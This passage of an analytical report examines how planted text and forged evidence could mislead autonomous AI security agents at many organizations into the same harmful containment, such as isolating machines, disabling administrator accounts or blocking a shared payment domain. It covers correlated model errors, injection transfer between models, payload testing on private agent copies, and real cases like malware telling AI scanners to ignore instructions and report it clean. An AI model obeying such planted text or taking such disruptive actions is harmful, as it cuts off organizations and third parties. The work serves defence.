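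The error rate of two in 16 depends on how common attacks are, and the simulation contained dozens a day on a company of 200 people. If attacks were a tenth as common and harmless look-alikes stayed as frequent, correct actions would fall from 14 to about 1.4 a day while mistakes stayed at two, so most of the automatic actions would be mistakes.

An agent should require more evidence before an action that could do more harm. Let *p* be the probability that the target is hostile, *L* the loss that immediate containment would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm that containment would do if it is not. Acting immediately is better than doing nothing when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). Suppose *L* is 20, measured in the same unit as *C*. If isolating one laptop by mistake does 1 unit of harm, the agent should act once *p* exceeds about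 5%. If blocking the payment company by mistake does 80 units, it should wait until *p* exceeds 80%. False evidence raises the agent's estimate of *p* while the true value stays low.

*BlueSTAR* (2026), which describes an autonomous defence system, argues that the best time to act is almost never when certainty is highest, because by then the attacker has moved on. It recommends deciding when to act based on the asset's value and whether the action is reversible, and it supports blocking a privileged account at the first sign of misuse. That advice is sound when an administrator can restore the account in minutes, but an attacker who can forge that sign can lock out the administrators.

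Some checks take very little time. In the payment example, the agent could search last month's connection records during the same investigation, while asking a person might add 20 minutes. A test that measured only wrong containment would not show how well an agent weighed the value of a check against the delay. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) proposes that agents justify each containment action by its effect on security, availability and the business, and predict what would happen if they did nothing. An attacker can gain from either wrong or late containment. If a SOC reacts to one provoked outage by slowing down all containment, the next real intruder has more time to steal data.

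## Why different agents can make the same mistake

A mass outage requires many agents to fail on the same text. Suppose an attacker tries to trick two organizations' agents into taking containment action against something harmless, and each agent does so in 20% of attempts. If their errors are independent, both fail in only 4% of attempts. If they always fail on the same attempts, both fail in 20%. Error correlation, written ρ, measures how much the agents' errors occur on the same inputs. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when they always coincide.

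### What the agents have in common

Reading the same text can at most make agents' errors similar. In the payment-company example, the program shows every agent the same misleading connections, but one agent may check last month's records and another may not. But a forgery that the local records don't contradict could mislead almost any investigator.

Agents that run on the same language model also share its weaknesses, so their errors are more alike. The errors are still not identical, because the software usually picks each word partly at random and each organization's records surround the planted text with different material. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes work on the component-sharing hypothesis, the idea that many decision-makers are more likely to all turn down the same people when they use the same model or models trained on the same data. If that is right, organizations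 that buy models from different developers may still see correlated errors, because those models may share training data.

Customers of one product usually also share the vendor's standing instructions and tools. Nakajima's trials showed that the wording of a request can decide whether an attack works. Customers who share the vendor's wording therefore share the weaknesses of that wording as well as the protection it gives. Their agents can still make different errors because they work with different data and have different permissions.

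Agents also look up addresses, domains and files in enrichment services such as VirusTotal, which supply background like an item's age or other scanners' results. A false entry there reaches every agent that looks it up, even if the agents have no vendor or model in common. The agents can weigh the entry differently, so their verdicts will be similar rather than identical, unless they are instructed to treat a bad reputation as proof.

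When a vendor judges a file or domain once and reuses the verdict for every customer, a wrong verdict gives them all the same error. Antivirus companies have long done something similar with signatures. Vendors of language-model agents also have a reason to reuse verdicts, since investigating one phishing email separately for 5,000 customers costs far more than investigating it once. This is an inference from older products and the cost of running models, and it is unclear how many vendors of defensive agents reuse verdicts.

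Reusing a verdict also means that a model's random errors affect many agents at once. Suppose a text misleads a model on 30% of runs. If 1,000 agents each investigate it, about 300 will go wrong. If the vendor investigates once and reuses the verdict, there is a 30% chance that all 1,000 will go wrong; otherwise, none will. An attacker who can see the verdict could improve these odds by submitting altered versions until one gets the false verdict.

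### How often models make the same errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a second set, where most questions had ten choices, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

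Models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. On the second set, sharing a company added about 7 percentage points to this agreement, and sharing an architecture added about 8. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed, so security teams that each choose the best model available may end up with models that make similar errors. Some of the similarity had no visible cause. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

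Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong, whereas ρ depends on how often the models are wrong on the same questions. An attack on one third party requires agents to err on the same input and in the same way. If the same text misleads two agents, but one isolates a laptop and the other blocks a domain, their errors don't combine into an attack on either target.

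Kim and colleagues also simulated employers that use models to screen job applicants, which is closer to many organizations blocking the same company. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got no interview. Some of that gap is legitimate, since all the employers had the same job description and some applicants were presumably a poor fit for it.

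#### Forecasts by three developers' models

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been settled. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Leaving out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the average correlation. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single forecaster with random noise added.

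That conclusion is too strong, because every model's error is calculated from the same outcome. Two forecasters who independently pick random numbers between 40% and 60% will both be much too low whenever the answer is yes and much too high whenever it is no. If half of the answers are yes, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.99. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but the comparison is fair only if the earlier research calculated errors in the same way. A better sign of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

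#### Copies of one model

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* by scoring each answer as right or wrong. They gave small open models two-choice questions from a test built around common misconceptions. Across four model families, the errors of copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. At 0.68, ten agents carry about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Adding agents hardly helped, since 40 copies of Llama were equivalent to about 1.5 independent agents.

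Suppose each agent is wrong 30% of the time. With a correlation of 0.68, if one agent is wrong, another will be wrong on the same question about 78% of the time. With a correlation of 0.40, which Begin and colleagues found between different families, that figure falls to about 58%.

They also measured how much various differences between agents lower the correlation. The first three rows of the table are for copies of Llama.

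| What differed between the agents | ρ | Ten agents are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Only a little randomness in choosing words | 0.85 | 1.16 |
| More randomness | 0.54 | 1.72 |
| Assigned roles, such as sceptic or domain expert | 0.44 | 2.05 |
| Model family | 0.40 | 2.19 |

Adding even more randomness lowered the correlation to 0.21, but accuracy fell from about 70% to 62%. The third row suggests that different instructions can reduce the correlation between copies of one model almost as much as changing the model does. This could help organizations that write their own instructions, but not customers who all use the vendor's.

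Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity to preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people or other models rate higher. In the Tulu 3 family, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Those figures compare copies of one model, so they don't show that preference training makes different developers' models more alike.

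Begin and colleagues acknowledge that questions about misconceptions may inflate the correlation, because models learn the same misconceptions from their training data. This may be less of a drawback here, since an attacker who plants false evidence is also trying to suggest a tempting wrong answer.

### Whether a text that fools one model fools others

More direct evidence comes from researchers who developed planted text against one model and then tried it on others. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method from 2023, searches for a string of mostly meaningless characters that makes a model comply with an attacker's request. The search uses the model's internal parameters, so an attacker has to run it on an open model and hope the string also works on closed ones. A string that worked on all models would be ideal for a mass attack.

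Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that such strings work mostly on models from the same family. They developed strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and kept those that had worked on it at least once. The strings meant to work across many tasks succeeded in 47.5% of attempts on Qwen3-4B and in 22% to 36% on three larger Qwen models. The rate was below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

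Attacks in ordinary language can transfer between models much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Usually, the agent's reply also had to conceal the attack. The researchers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest target, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the easier targets, never worked on Opus 4.5.

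*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports the same asymmetry. On average, other models also failed on 82.5% of the tasks where an injection hijacked GPT-5, but on only 39.1% of those where one hijacked DeepSeek-R1. An injection that hijacks the most resistant model is therefore the most dangerous to many organizations at once, though it is also the hardest to find.

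In the competition, 63 nearly identical attacks used a template that framed the agent's task as a simulation with a fake control panel. Together, they worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier competition with 22 models, reports that models from the same developer, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, had similar weaknesses. The paper warns of correlated failures across AI systems.

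These transfer rates probably overstate what an attacker could achieve across many SOCs. Each replay changed the model but kept the same scenario, including the agent's task and the surrounding text, whereas SOCs differ in much more than their model. Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition could also read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, but an outsider can see little of what happens inside a SOC.

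#### Attackers that write new text for each target

A more recent test suggests that an attacker may not need one text that works everywhere. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small model to write injections by rewarding it whenever a target model carried out the planted task. The small model never succeeded when trained directly against GPT-5.6-Terra, so it had no rewards to learn from. The researchers therefore trained it against two easier OpenAI models first.

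With ten tries per case, the resulting attacker beat GPT-5.6-Terra in 45% of cases. It also succeeded against six models it had never trained on, including GPT-6-Luna, which it beat in 47.3% of cases. The attacker wrote new text for each case, so the result shows that a way of writing attacks can transfer between models, but gives little evidence of whether any single text can.

An attacker can send ten versions of an email or web request, so this method would suit those better than a single entry in a poisoned feed. A single try against GPT-5.6-Terra succeeded 18.3% of the time.

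#### Planted text without instructions

All of these attacks planted instructions. *NameTrap* (2026) describes something closer to false evidence. Researchers planted misleading variable names in code to make coding agents write a security flaw. In 171 of 261 pairings, names developed with one model caused the flaw at least once on another. In 68 pairings, the names worked better on the second model than on the first. Success rates varied widely, however. One set of names, developed with Claude Haiku 4.5, worked on all ten models tested, but in between 5% and 55% of attempts depending on the model. Planted text can mislead many models without giving them instructions, though a misleading variable name is very different from a false accusation against a supplier.

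### Reasons to expect agents to differ

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that claims about excess agreement depend on how much agreement one expects from independent models. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues. The baseline in that study treats every wrong answer to a question as equally likely. But some questions are harder than others, and some wrong answers are more plausible, so even unrelated models will tend to make the same mistakes. When Jo and colleagues included difficulty in the baseline and reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards, the excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

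In one of the two datasets, Jo and colleagues found clusters of models with a common origin, and they concluded that some excess similarity was real. Their method estimates how hard a question is from the models' own answers, so a fault that all the models share can look like a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the similarity seemed to disappear, and it came back as they added other developers' models.

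An attacker's forgery is like a test question made hard on purpose. If it deceives five unrelated models because it is convincing, the five organizations suffer the same outages as they would if the models shared a flaw. The objection matters more for any attempt to apply a published correlation to SOCs, because a figure of 0.4 or 0.7 depends partly on the test's mix of easy and hard questions, and a set of alerts doctored by attackers would have a different mix.

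In practice, an attack is also likely to have different results at different organizations, because models vary widely in how vulnerable they are. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of planted instructions, the share of attacks that compromised the agent ranged from 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41.9% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Two agents with such different rates can't fail on exactly the same cases. According to earlier research cited in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, even models that are equally accurate overall can give different answers on individual cases.

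Local context can matter even more than the model. In the Emerging Evaluations Project's tests, a payload that often worked among ten log entries never worked among 50. While developing OpenSec, Barnes noticed that models were less likely to contain anything when the evidence lacked realistic labels for its source and trustworthiness. The way an organization's software labels its records could therefore affect whether its agent acts. The agent's tools also matter, because an agent that misreads the evidence can't isolate a machine without a tool for doing so.

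Identical agents can respond differently to the same input because their outputs are partly random. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. This randomness protects any one organization some of the time, but if thousands of agents read the same text, an attack that works on half of all runs could still mislead about half of them.

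### The experiment that nobody has run

None of these studies measured whether security agents at different organizations fail together. OpenSec comes closest, since its agents can contain the wrong target, but Barnes reports only a separate error rate for each model. GPT-5.2 took a wrong action in 33 of 40 episodes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 18. If both models faced the same 40 episodes, both went wrong in 11 to 18 of them, compared with about 15 if their errors were independent. In that case, the correlation between their errors could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4.

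Two models that both go wrong often will inevitably go wrong in many of the same episodes. DeepSeek v3.2 took a wrong action in 26 of its 40 episodes, so if it faced the same episodes as GPT-5.2, both must have gone wrong in at least 19 of them. But they may have taken containment actions against different harmless targets. OpenSec put every model in the same simulated environment, so its results can't show how much differences between organizations would help.

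An experiment could use 20 simulated organizations that have different software, suppliers, log formats and permissions. Researchers would place five agents in each, built on models from several developers and with different vendors' instructions. They would write 100 texts that incriminate something harmless that all the organizations use, some with instructions to the agents and some with only false evidence. Running every agent on every text five times would take 50,000 runs. For each run, the researchers would record the action, the target and the time. They would also run the agents without the planted text to find out which mistakes the text caused.

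The researchers could then compare pairs of runs to separate the sources of similarity. Repeated runs of one agent at one organization differ only through randomness. Runs of the same agent at two organizations also differ in local context. Comparing two agents at the same organization that differ only in their model shows the effect of the model. To test enrichment services, the researchers could add a false entry to the simulated service that some of the organizations consult.

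Researchers would have to test real products to find out whether a vendor reuses verdicts across customers. They could submit the same harmless file from several accounts at one vendor and compare the results. If the explanations matched word for word, the vendor would probably be reusing one verdict.

Following Jo and colleagues' advice, the researchers should choose their baselines in advance and report the correlation twice, once allowing only for each agent's own error rate and once also allowing for how convincing each text is. If the result changes a lot, they should look for the reason. The sample should include models from many developers, so that a fault common to one family of models isn't mistaken for an unusually convincing text.

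An average over all 100 texts would understate the danger, because a real attacker would use the most effective one. The researchers should therefore also report how many agents that text misled into containing the same target. They should choose the text using half of the organizations and test it on the other half, because the best of 100 texts probably did well partly by luck.

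## How the errors add up to a mass outage

The damage from an attack depends on how many agents take a harmful action at about the same time, what each action stops, and how quickly people can undo it. If 300 organizations cut off their own machines and repair the mistake within minutes, their customers may hardly notice. But if the repairs take a day, the outages overlap and other companies suffer too.

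### What each action stops

| Action | What one command stops | Usual way to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating a machine | All network use by that machine, except a link to the security vendor | Release it from the vendor's console |
| Disabling an account | Every sign-in that uses the account | Enable the account again |
| Quarantining or deleting a file or email | Work that needs that file or message | Restore it from quarantine, or from a backup after a deletion |
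| Banning a file by its hash | That program on every machine in the organization | Lift the ban and restore any copies that the product removed |
| Blocking a domain or address | Every service that the organization reaches through it | Delete the firewall rule |

Some commands affect many machines at once. The security company Red Canary can automatically ban a file's hash across a whole organization, according to its *Response Actions for Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*. If false evidence incriminated a widely used program, one such ban could stop the program throughout the organization. Isolation normally takes a separate command for each machine. However, Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* warns that isolating a server that runs Hyper-V, software that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer, also cuts off all those virtual machines.

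Reversing the command may not be enough. Palo Alto Networks' *CrowdStrike Falcon* describes a playbook for false positives that releases the machine and sets the security software to allow the indicator in future. Without the second step, the same detection could isolate the machine again. If a defensive agent made the mistake, someone would also have to deal with the attacker's text in the log or feed, because it might cause the same mistake in the next investigation.

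### When isolation blocks its own reversal

The order to release an isolated machine has to reach it over the network, so security products leave one connection open. CrowdStrike's *How to Network Contain an Endpoint with Falcon Endpoint Protection* explains that an isolated machine can still reach CrowdStrike's cloud and any internal addresses the customer has listed. A person can normally release the machine from the console within seconds. Microsoft's Defender works similarly.

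This connection can fail. Microsoft warns that machines that reach the web through a proxy (an intermediate server) may not recover from isolation, and recommends isolating them less completely. A machine that sends all its traffic through a VPN, an encrypted tunnel to the company's network, can't reach the Defender service once it is isolated. Red Canary's *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation* explains that pressing the release button then has no effect, because the Defender software on the machine always starts the connection and receives the release command only when it next checks in.

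Red Canary suggests turning off the VPN and restarting the machine. If that fails, an administrator can download a script that forces the release. The script works only on Windows and only on the machine it was made for, and it expires after three days. Someone has to copy it to the machine and run it there. If each laptop took 15 minutes, ten technicians would need just over three working days to release 1,000 laptops.

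Even when releasing machines from isolation works, releasing a large number of them takes a long time. According to a 2024 version of Microsoft's *Release device from isolation API*, automated software can make up to 100 release requests a minute and 1,500 an hour. At that rate, releasing 10,000 machines takes a little over six hours. Automatic isolation is much faster. Microsoft reports that during a real attack on the company QNET, Defender isolated a machine 128 seconds after the first detection, before any analyst had acted.

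A machine that was switched off during the attack can still lose its network connection later. Microsoft's security software keeps trying to isolate such a machine for up to three days, so unless someone cancels the order, an employee who turns on a laptop on Monday could lose network access because of a mistake made on Saturday.

If Defender automatically isolates a device by mistake and nobody notices, the isolation ends by itself after a set time, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. The feature is for employees' workstations, so it shouldn't isolate a server. Microsoft's announcement mentions the automatic release but not whether it would work on a machine that can't reach the Defender service.

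Connecting products from several vendors can also complicate a repair. Mimecast's *Incydr Flow* describes a connection that lets Mimecast's software make CrowdStrike isolate a user's machines, but staff have to release them in CrowdStrike itself. The security vendor ThreatDown points out that a machine isolated by CrowdStrike can't look up domain names. Another company's repair tool therefore works only if the customer has already allowed the IP addresses it uses.

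If the agent mistakenly blocked the security vendor's own domain at the firewall, every machine could lose this connection at once. Addington gives a similar example. An agent notices an attacker smuggling data out through DNS, the system that turns domain names into addresses, and blocks the organization's DNS server, which stops the smuggling but leaves the network unusable.

### Lockouts that include the administrators

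Disabling an account is easy to undo as long as someone with the authority to re-enable it can still sign in. Enriquez (2026), in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, studied how an attacker could deliberately trigger automated containment to lock a company's users out. In a test reported in CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), Enriquez imitated an intruder working through several of the 18 user accounts on a network, and Defender's attack disruption disabled all 18. One belonged to the administrator of the Windows domain, the system that manages the company's accounts and machines, and the domain became inaccessible.

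The test involved one product and one small network, and Enriquez had to act inside that network. An email or web request from outside would not have been enough. A defensive agent misled by planted text might disable the same accounts without any intrusion, but nobody has tested this.

Microsoft advises organizations to keep at least two emergency accounts for its sign-in service, Entra ID, in case administrators lose access. These help only if the agent can't disable them too. Customers can exempt these accounts from attack disruption, although Microsoft generally discourages exemptions.

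Staff may also take time to realize that their own defences caused the lockout. CSO Online describes an incident from spring 2025 that Enriquez witnessed. An employee had entered a password on a fake website, and Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several machines. The analysts didn't know these changes were automatic, so they suspected an intruder was spreading through the network and called in security leaders. Defender had responded to a real threat, but the confusion would have been the same after a false alarm.

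In April 2025, Entra ID accidentally caused a mass lockout by wrongly flagging users at many organizations as high-risk, as Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) reports. Microsoft explained that it had mistakenly stored some users' login tokens, which keep users signed in. When it cancelled the tokens as a precaution, it accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked.

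Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) describes how this affected one organization. The author was locked out of Teams on a Saturday morning, saw no warning on Microsoft's service health page, and traced the cause through the logs. He regained access by resetting his password. Administrators could also mark affected users as safe. Only one account was affected at his organization, but others reported several, and neither article gives a total.

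These lockouts show that false alerts from one shared source can set off the same automatic response at many organizations within hours, although no attacker or language model caused them. Each organization could then repair the damage separately, which is harder when the agents have all blocked someone outside their organizations.

### Why blocking a shared service is different

When 300 organizations isolate their own machines, 300 teams can repair the damage at the same time. If they all block a payment company's domain instead, the company has to ask each of them to lift the block. The organizations' staff may not know that they need to repair anything, because they see one website fail and may assume that the payment company has a problem. If the 300 organizations are among the company's 2,000 business customers, it loses 15% of those customers until they lift the blocks. If its support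 staff can reach 20 organizations an hour, and each organization lifts the block immediately, ending all the blocks takes 15 hours.

A block on a numeric address can also cut off companies that the attacker never chose, because many unrelated websites may share one address.

### How many organizations would act

Suppose a vendor has 20,000 customers, and an attacker plants a text that could reach the agents of all of them. The expected number of organizations whose agents carry out the harmful action is:

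organizations acting = customers × share reading in time × hijack rate × share able to act alone × share not stopped by a limit

20,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 300

These numbers are made up to show how the factors combine. Half of the agents read the text before someone removes it, the text misleads 20% of those, 30% of the misled agents can act without approval, and a limit fails to stop half of those. The attack therefore affects 1.5% of the customers. Halving any one of the four fractions would halve that percentage.

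Each factor hides some difficulties:

- The share reading in time depends on how often each agent checks the feed and how quickly its owner corrects it.
- The hijack rate should count only agents that try to take the harmful action, which most published rates don't measure.
- The share able to act alone depends on the action. An organization may let its agent block a domain without approval but not isolate a server.
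- The share not stopped by a limit depends on the action too. Addington's prototype asks a person to decide once an agent takes more than three medium-risk actions within a minute. This would interrupt an agent that was isolating hundreds of machines, but not one that blocked a single domain. If no limit applied to blocking, the expected number would be 600.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that they are unrelated. Organizations that let agents act alone may also have the agents that read feeds most often. If all of those agents read the text in time, the expected number doubles to 600. The number could also be lower, for instance if the organizations that allow the most autonomy also set the strictest limits.

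The number of organizations down at once, out of the 300, depends on when their agents act and how long recovery takes. If the agents act at times spread evenly over a day and each organization needs an hour to recover, only about 12 or 13 are down at a typical moment. If recovery takes eight hours, about 100 are. If all the agents act within the same ten minutes, nearly all 300 organizations are down at once, even if each recovers within an hour.

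The calculation counts a corner shop and a hospital equally, so it can't measure the damage. If each of the 300 organizations isolated 1,000 machines, 300,000 would be offline. A faulty CrowdStrike update in July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines by Microsoft's estimate, and staff had to repair many by hand.

### Why the average can mislead

An expected number is an average over many possible attacks, and the result of a single attack may be very different. The error correlation ρ determines how different. Suppose *N* agents read a text and each has the same probability *p* of making the harmful mistake. On average, *Np* agents go wrong, whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how widely the number varies around this average, is:

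variance = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent errors. The part inside the brackets accounts for pairs of agents that tend to err together. There are *N*(*N* − 1) such pairs, counting each in both orders, and each adds ρ*p*(1 − *p*) to the variance. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is in the same unit as the average.

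Suppose 1,000 agents can all act alone, and the attacker picks a payload without testing it. One payload in ten works, misleading each agent with a probability of 20%, and the others mislead no agents. Each agent then has a 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% chance of erring, so on average 20 agents err.

Any two agents both err with a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4%. If their errors were independent, this would be 2% of 2%, or 0.04%. The correlation ρ is the difference, 0.0036, divided by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0196. The result is about 0.18, well below the values researchers have measured between copies of one model on test questions.

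With this modest correlation, the term in square brackets is about 184, so the standard deviation is about 60 agents. If the errors were independent, it would be 4.4.

This attack misleads no agents nine times out of ten and about 200 agents one time in ten, for an average of about 20. If the errors were independent, with the same average, the chance of misleading even 100 agents would be negligible. Begin and colleagues found a less extreme version of this pattern when ten copies of a model answered the same questions. All ten copies were right, or all ten were wrong, on more questions than independent errors would produce.

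Begin and colleagues also divide *N* by the same term to calculate how many independent agents a group is worth. In this example, the 1,000 agents are worth about 5.4 independent ones. Adding more agents would hardly make the share that errs more predictable, because the main uncertainty is whether the payload works at all.

The formula assumes that every agent has the same error rate and every pair has the same correlation. Real organizations would form clusters, for example around a shared vendor, and an attack might mislead most of the agents in one cluster and none in another. An average ρ would not show this difference.

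### What "correlated by design" means

An attacker can test payloads on a private copy of the agent until one works, then send only that one. The tested payload misleads 200 of the 1,000 agents on average, ten times as many as an untested payload picked at random.

Once the attacker has chosen this payload, each agent errs independently with a probability of 20%. The correlation between the agents' errors is now zero, and the standard deviation of the number of errors is only about 13. But about 200 organizations still suffer the same harmful action, on the same day if their agents read the text at the same time.

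The errors are "correlated by design" because the attacker chose a text that misleads many agents and delivered it to all of them. The agents don't have to influence one another or fail on exactly the same runs. Since the same texts tend to mislead different agents, choosing such a text raises the error rate of every agent.

A second formula makes this more precise. Let *q* be the probability that a given payload misleads an agent, and assume that agents err independently once the payload is fixed. The average of *q* over all payloads is *p*, and:

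ρ = variance of *q* ÷ [*p*(1 − *p*)]

If every payload works equally well, *q* doesn't vary, the correlation is zero, and the attacker gains nothing by testing payloads. The more the payloads differ, the higher the correlation and the more an attacker can gain by finding a good one. In each row of the table, an untested payload misleads 20 of 1,000 agents on average.

| Which payloads work | ρ | Standard deviation, untested payload | Agents misled on average by a payload that works |
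|---|---|---|---|
| Every payload, with a probability of 2% per agent | 0 | 4.4 | 20 |
| One in ten, with a probability of 20% per agent | 0.18 | 60 | 200 |
| One in 50, always | 1 | 140 | 1,000 |

A low average success rate is therefore little reassurance if a few payloads do much better than the rest. The earlier estimate of 300 organizations used a hijack rate of 0.2, so it applies to an attacker who already has a working payload. For an attacker who sends an untested payload from the same mix, the average hijack rate is 0.02 and the expected number of organizations is 30.

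Testing can be quick if the attacker can run the same kind of agent. If one payload in ten works, the attacker has to test ten on average to find one that does. If a working payload succeeds on 20% of runs, 20 runs will include at least one success about 99% of the time. At 20 runs per payload, the search takes about 200 runs on average.

These numbers are valid only if the private copy behaves like the targets' agents. A payload that succeeds in 20% of the attacker's tests might mislead only 5% of real agents, or 50 of the 1,000 instead of 200, because their instructions, data and tools differ from the copy's. The calculation also depends on errors being independent once the payload is fixed, which they are not if a vendor reuses one verdict for all its customers.

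### What an attacker gains by repeating the attack

Randomness in an agent's output protects an organization from some attacks, but an attacker who can repeat the attack also benefits from it. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of misleading an agent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.2)^10 ≈ 0.89

Ten attempts would therefore mislead about 890 of 1,000 agents at least once. If instead the text misleads the same 20% of agents every time and never misleads the others, ten attempts mislead no more agents than one. The two cases look identical after a single attempt. In an intermediate case, where half of the agents are immune and the other half have a 40% chance of failing each time, the first attempt still misleads 20% of all agents, and ten attempts mislead about 50%.

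Two of the experiments on single models suggest that repeated attempts help less than the formula implies. Yin and colleagues' attacking model succeeded against GPT-5.6-Terra in 18.3% of single attempts. If attempts were independent, it would have succeeded within ten attempts in about 87% of cases, but it did so in 45%. In Canale's tests on Gemini 4, the success rate was 17% after one attempt and didn't rise with three more, though it would have reached about 53% if attempts were independent. Some cases were evidently much harder for the attackers than others, so attempts that followed a failure were less likely to succeed than first attempts.

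Repeated attempts also cause less simultaneous damage if organizations recover between them. Suppose the attempts are independent and an hour apart. If every organization recovers within an hour, about 200 of the 1,000 are affected at once. If recovery takes two hours, the outages from two attempts overlap, and about 360 are affected at once. If no organization recovers before the tenth attempt, about 890 are affected at once.

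Each attempt also gives defenders another chance to notice the campaign. Suppose there is a 20% chance after each attempt that the vendor discovers it and blocks all further attempts. An attacker planning ten independent attempts would then mislead about 55% of the agents on average, instead of 89%. This assumes that the vendor is as likely to discover an attempt that misleads nobody as one that causes hundreds of outages. In practice, a successful attempt would probably be easier to notice, so the vendor might stop the attacker soon after the first large outage but take much longer to discover a series of failed attempts.

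## What attackers have done so far, and what they would gain

Attackers have been writing text for AI security tools to read since at least June 2025. In the best-documented examples, which come from malware and scams, attackers either ask the tool for a clean verdict or try to stop it from finishing its analysis. To cause a mass outage, an attacker would instead have to provoke a harmful response. The researchers who found these examples did not report anyone trying that on a security agent.

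### Requests for a clean verdict

In early June 2025, somebody in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a malware sample to VirusTotal. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes the program, which its author had named Skynet. It contained a message telling any AI model to forget its instructions and answer that it had found no malware. The message failed on both OpenAI models that Check Point tried, o3 and GPT-4.1. The program seemed half finished, since it printed the data it collected instead of sending it anywhere. Check Point could not tell whether the author meant the message seriously.

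By December 2025 a scammer was trying something similar for money. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, describes a web page that advertised "military glasses" at a fake discount. The page contained a hidden message to AI ad reviewers, saying that a compliance team had already approved the page. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such text has deceived an AI ad reviewer in real use.

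Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) covers scripts that customers had uploaded to run on its servers, many of them to disguise internet traffic. In March 2026 the company found one containing thousands of lines, in several languages, that assured AI reviewers the code was legitimate. Cloudflare then added similar assurances to 100 scripts it had confirmed were malicious or abusive, and had seven models judge them. With 1,000 assurances in each script, five models flagged more scripts than they had without any, and two flagged fewer. Adding fewer than 1,000 helped the attacker in some cases.

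Criminals have also attacked AI scanners during real break-ins. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* summarizes a 2026 report by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. In March Mandiant responded to incidents linked to the group TeamPCP, which used prompt injection against coding assistants and security scanners built on language models. The article doesn't describe what the group told the scanners to do, but the group was stealing credentials and company data, so it probably wanted the scanners to miss something.

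### Attempts to stop the analysis

Most of the cases published in June 2026 worked differently. Shai-Hulud is a worm that spreads through packages, which are ready-made code that developers download from public registries. SecurityWeek reports 471 malicious artifacts across two of these registries. In a June wave known as Hades, the malicious file began with what looked like a request for help with biological and nuclear weapons, according to SC Media. AI models refuse such requests, and the attackers apparently hoped a scanner's model would refuse to read any further.

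*Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security company Socket, which examined the embedded text. Socket thought the text could make a poorly built scanner refuse, become confused or give its verdict too early, but noted that ordinary detection methods still worked.

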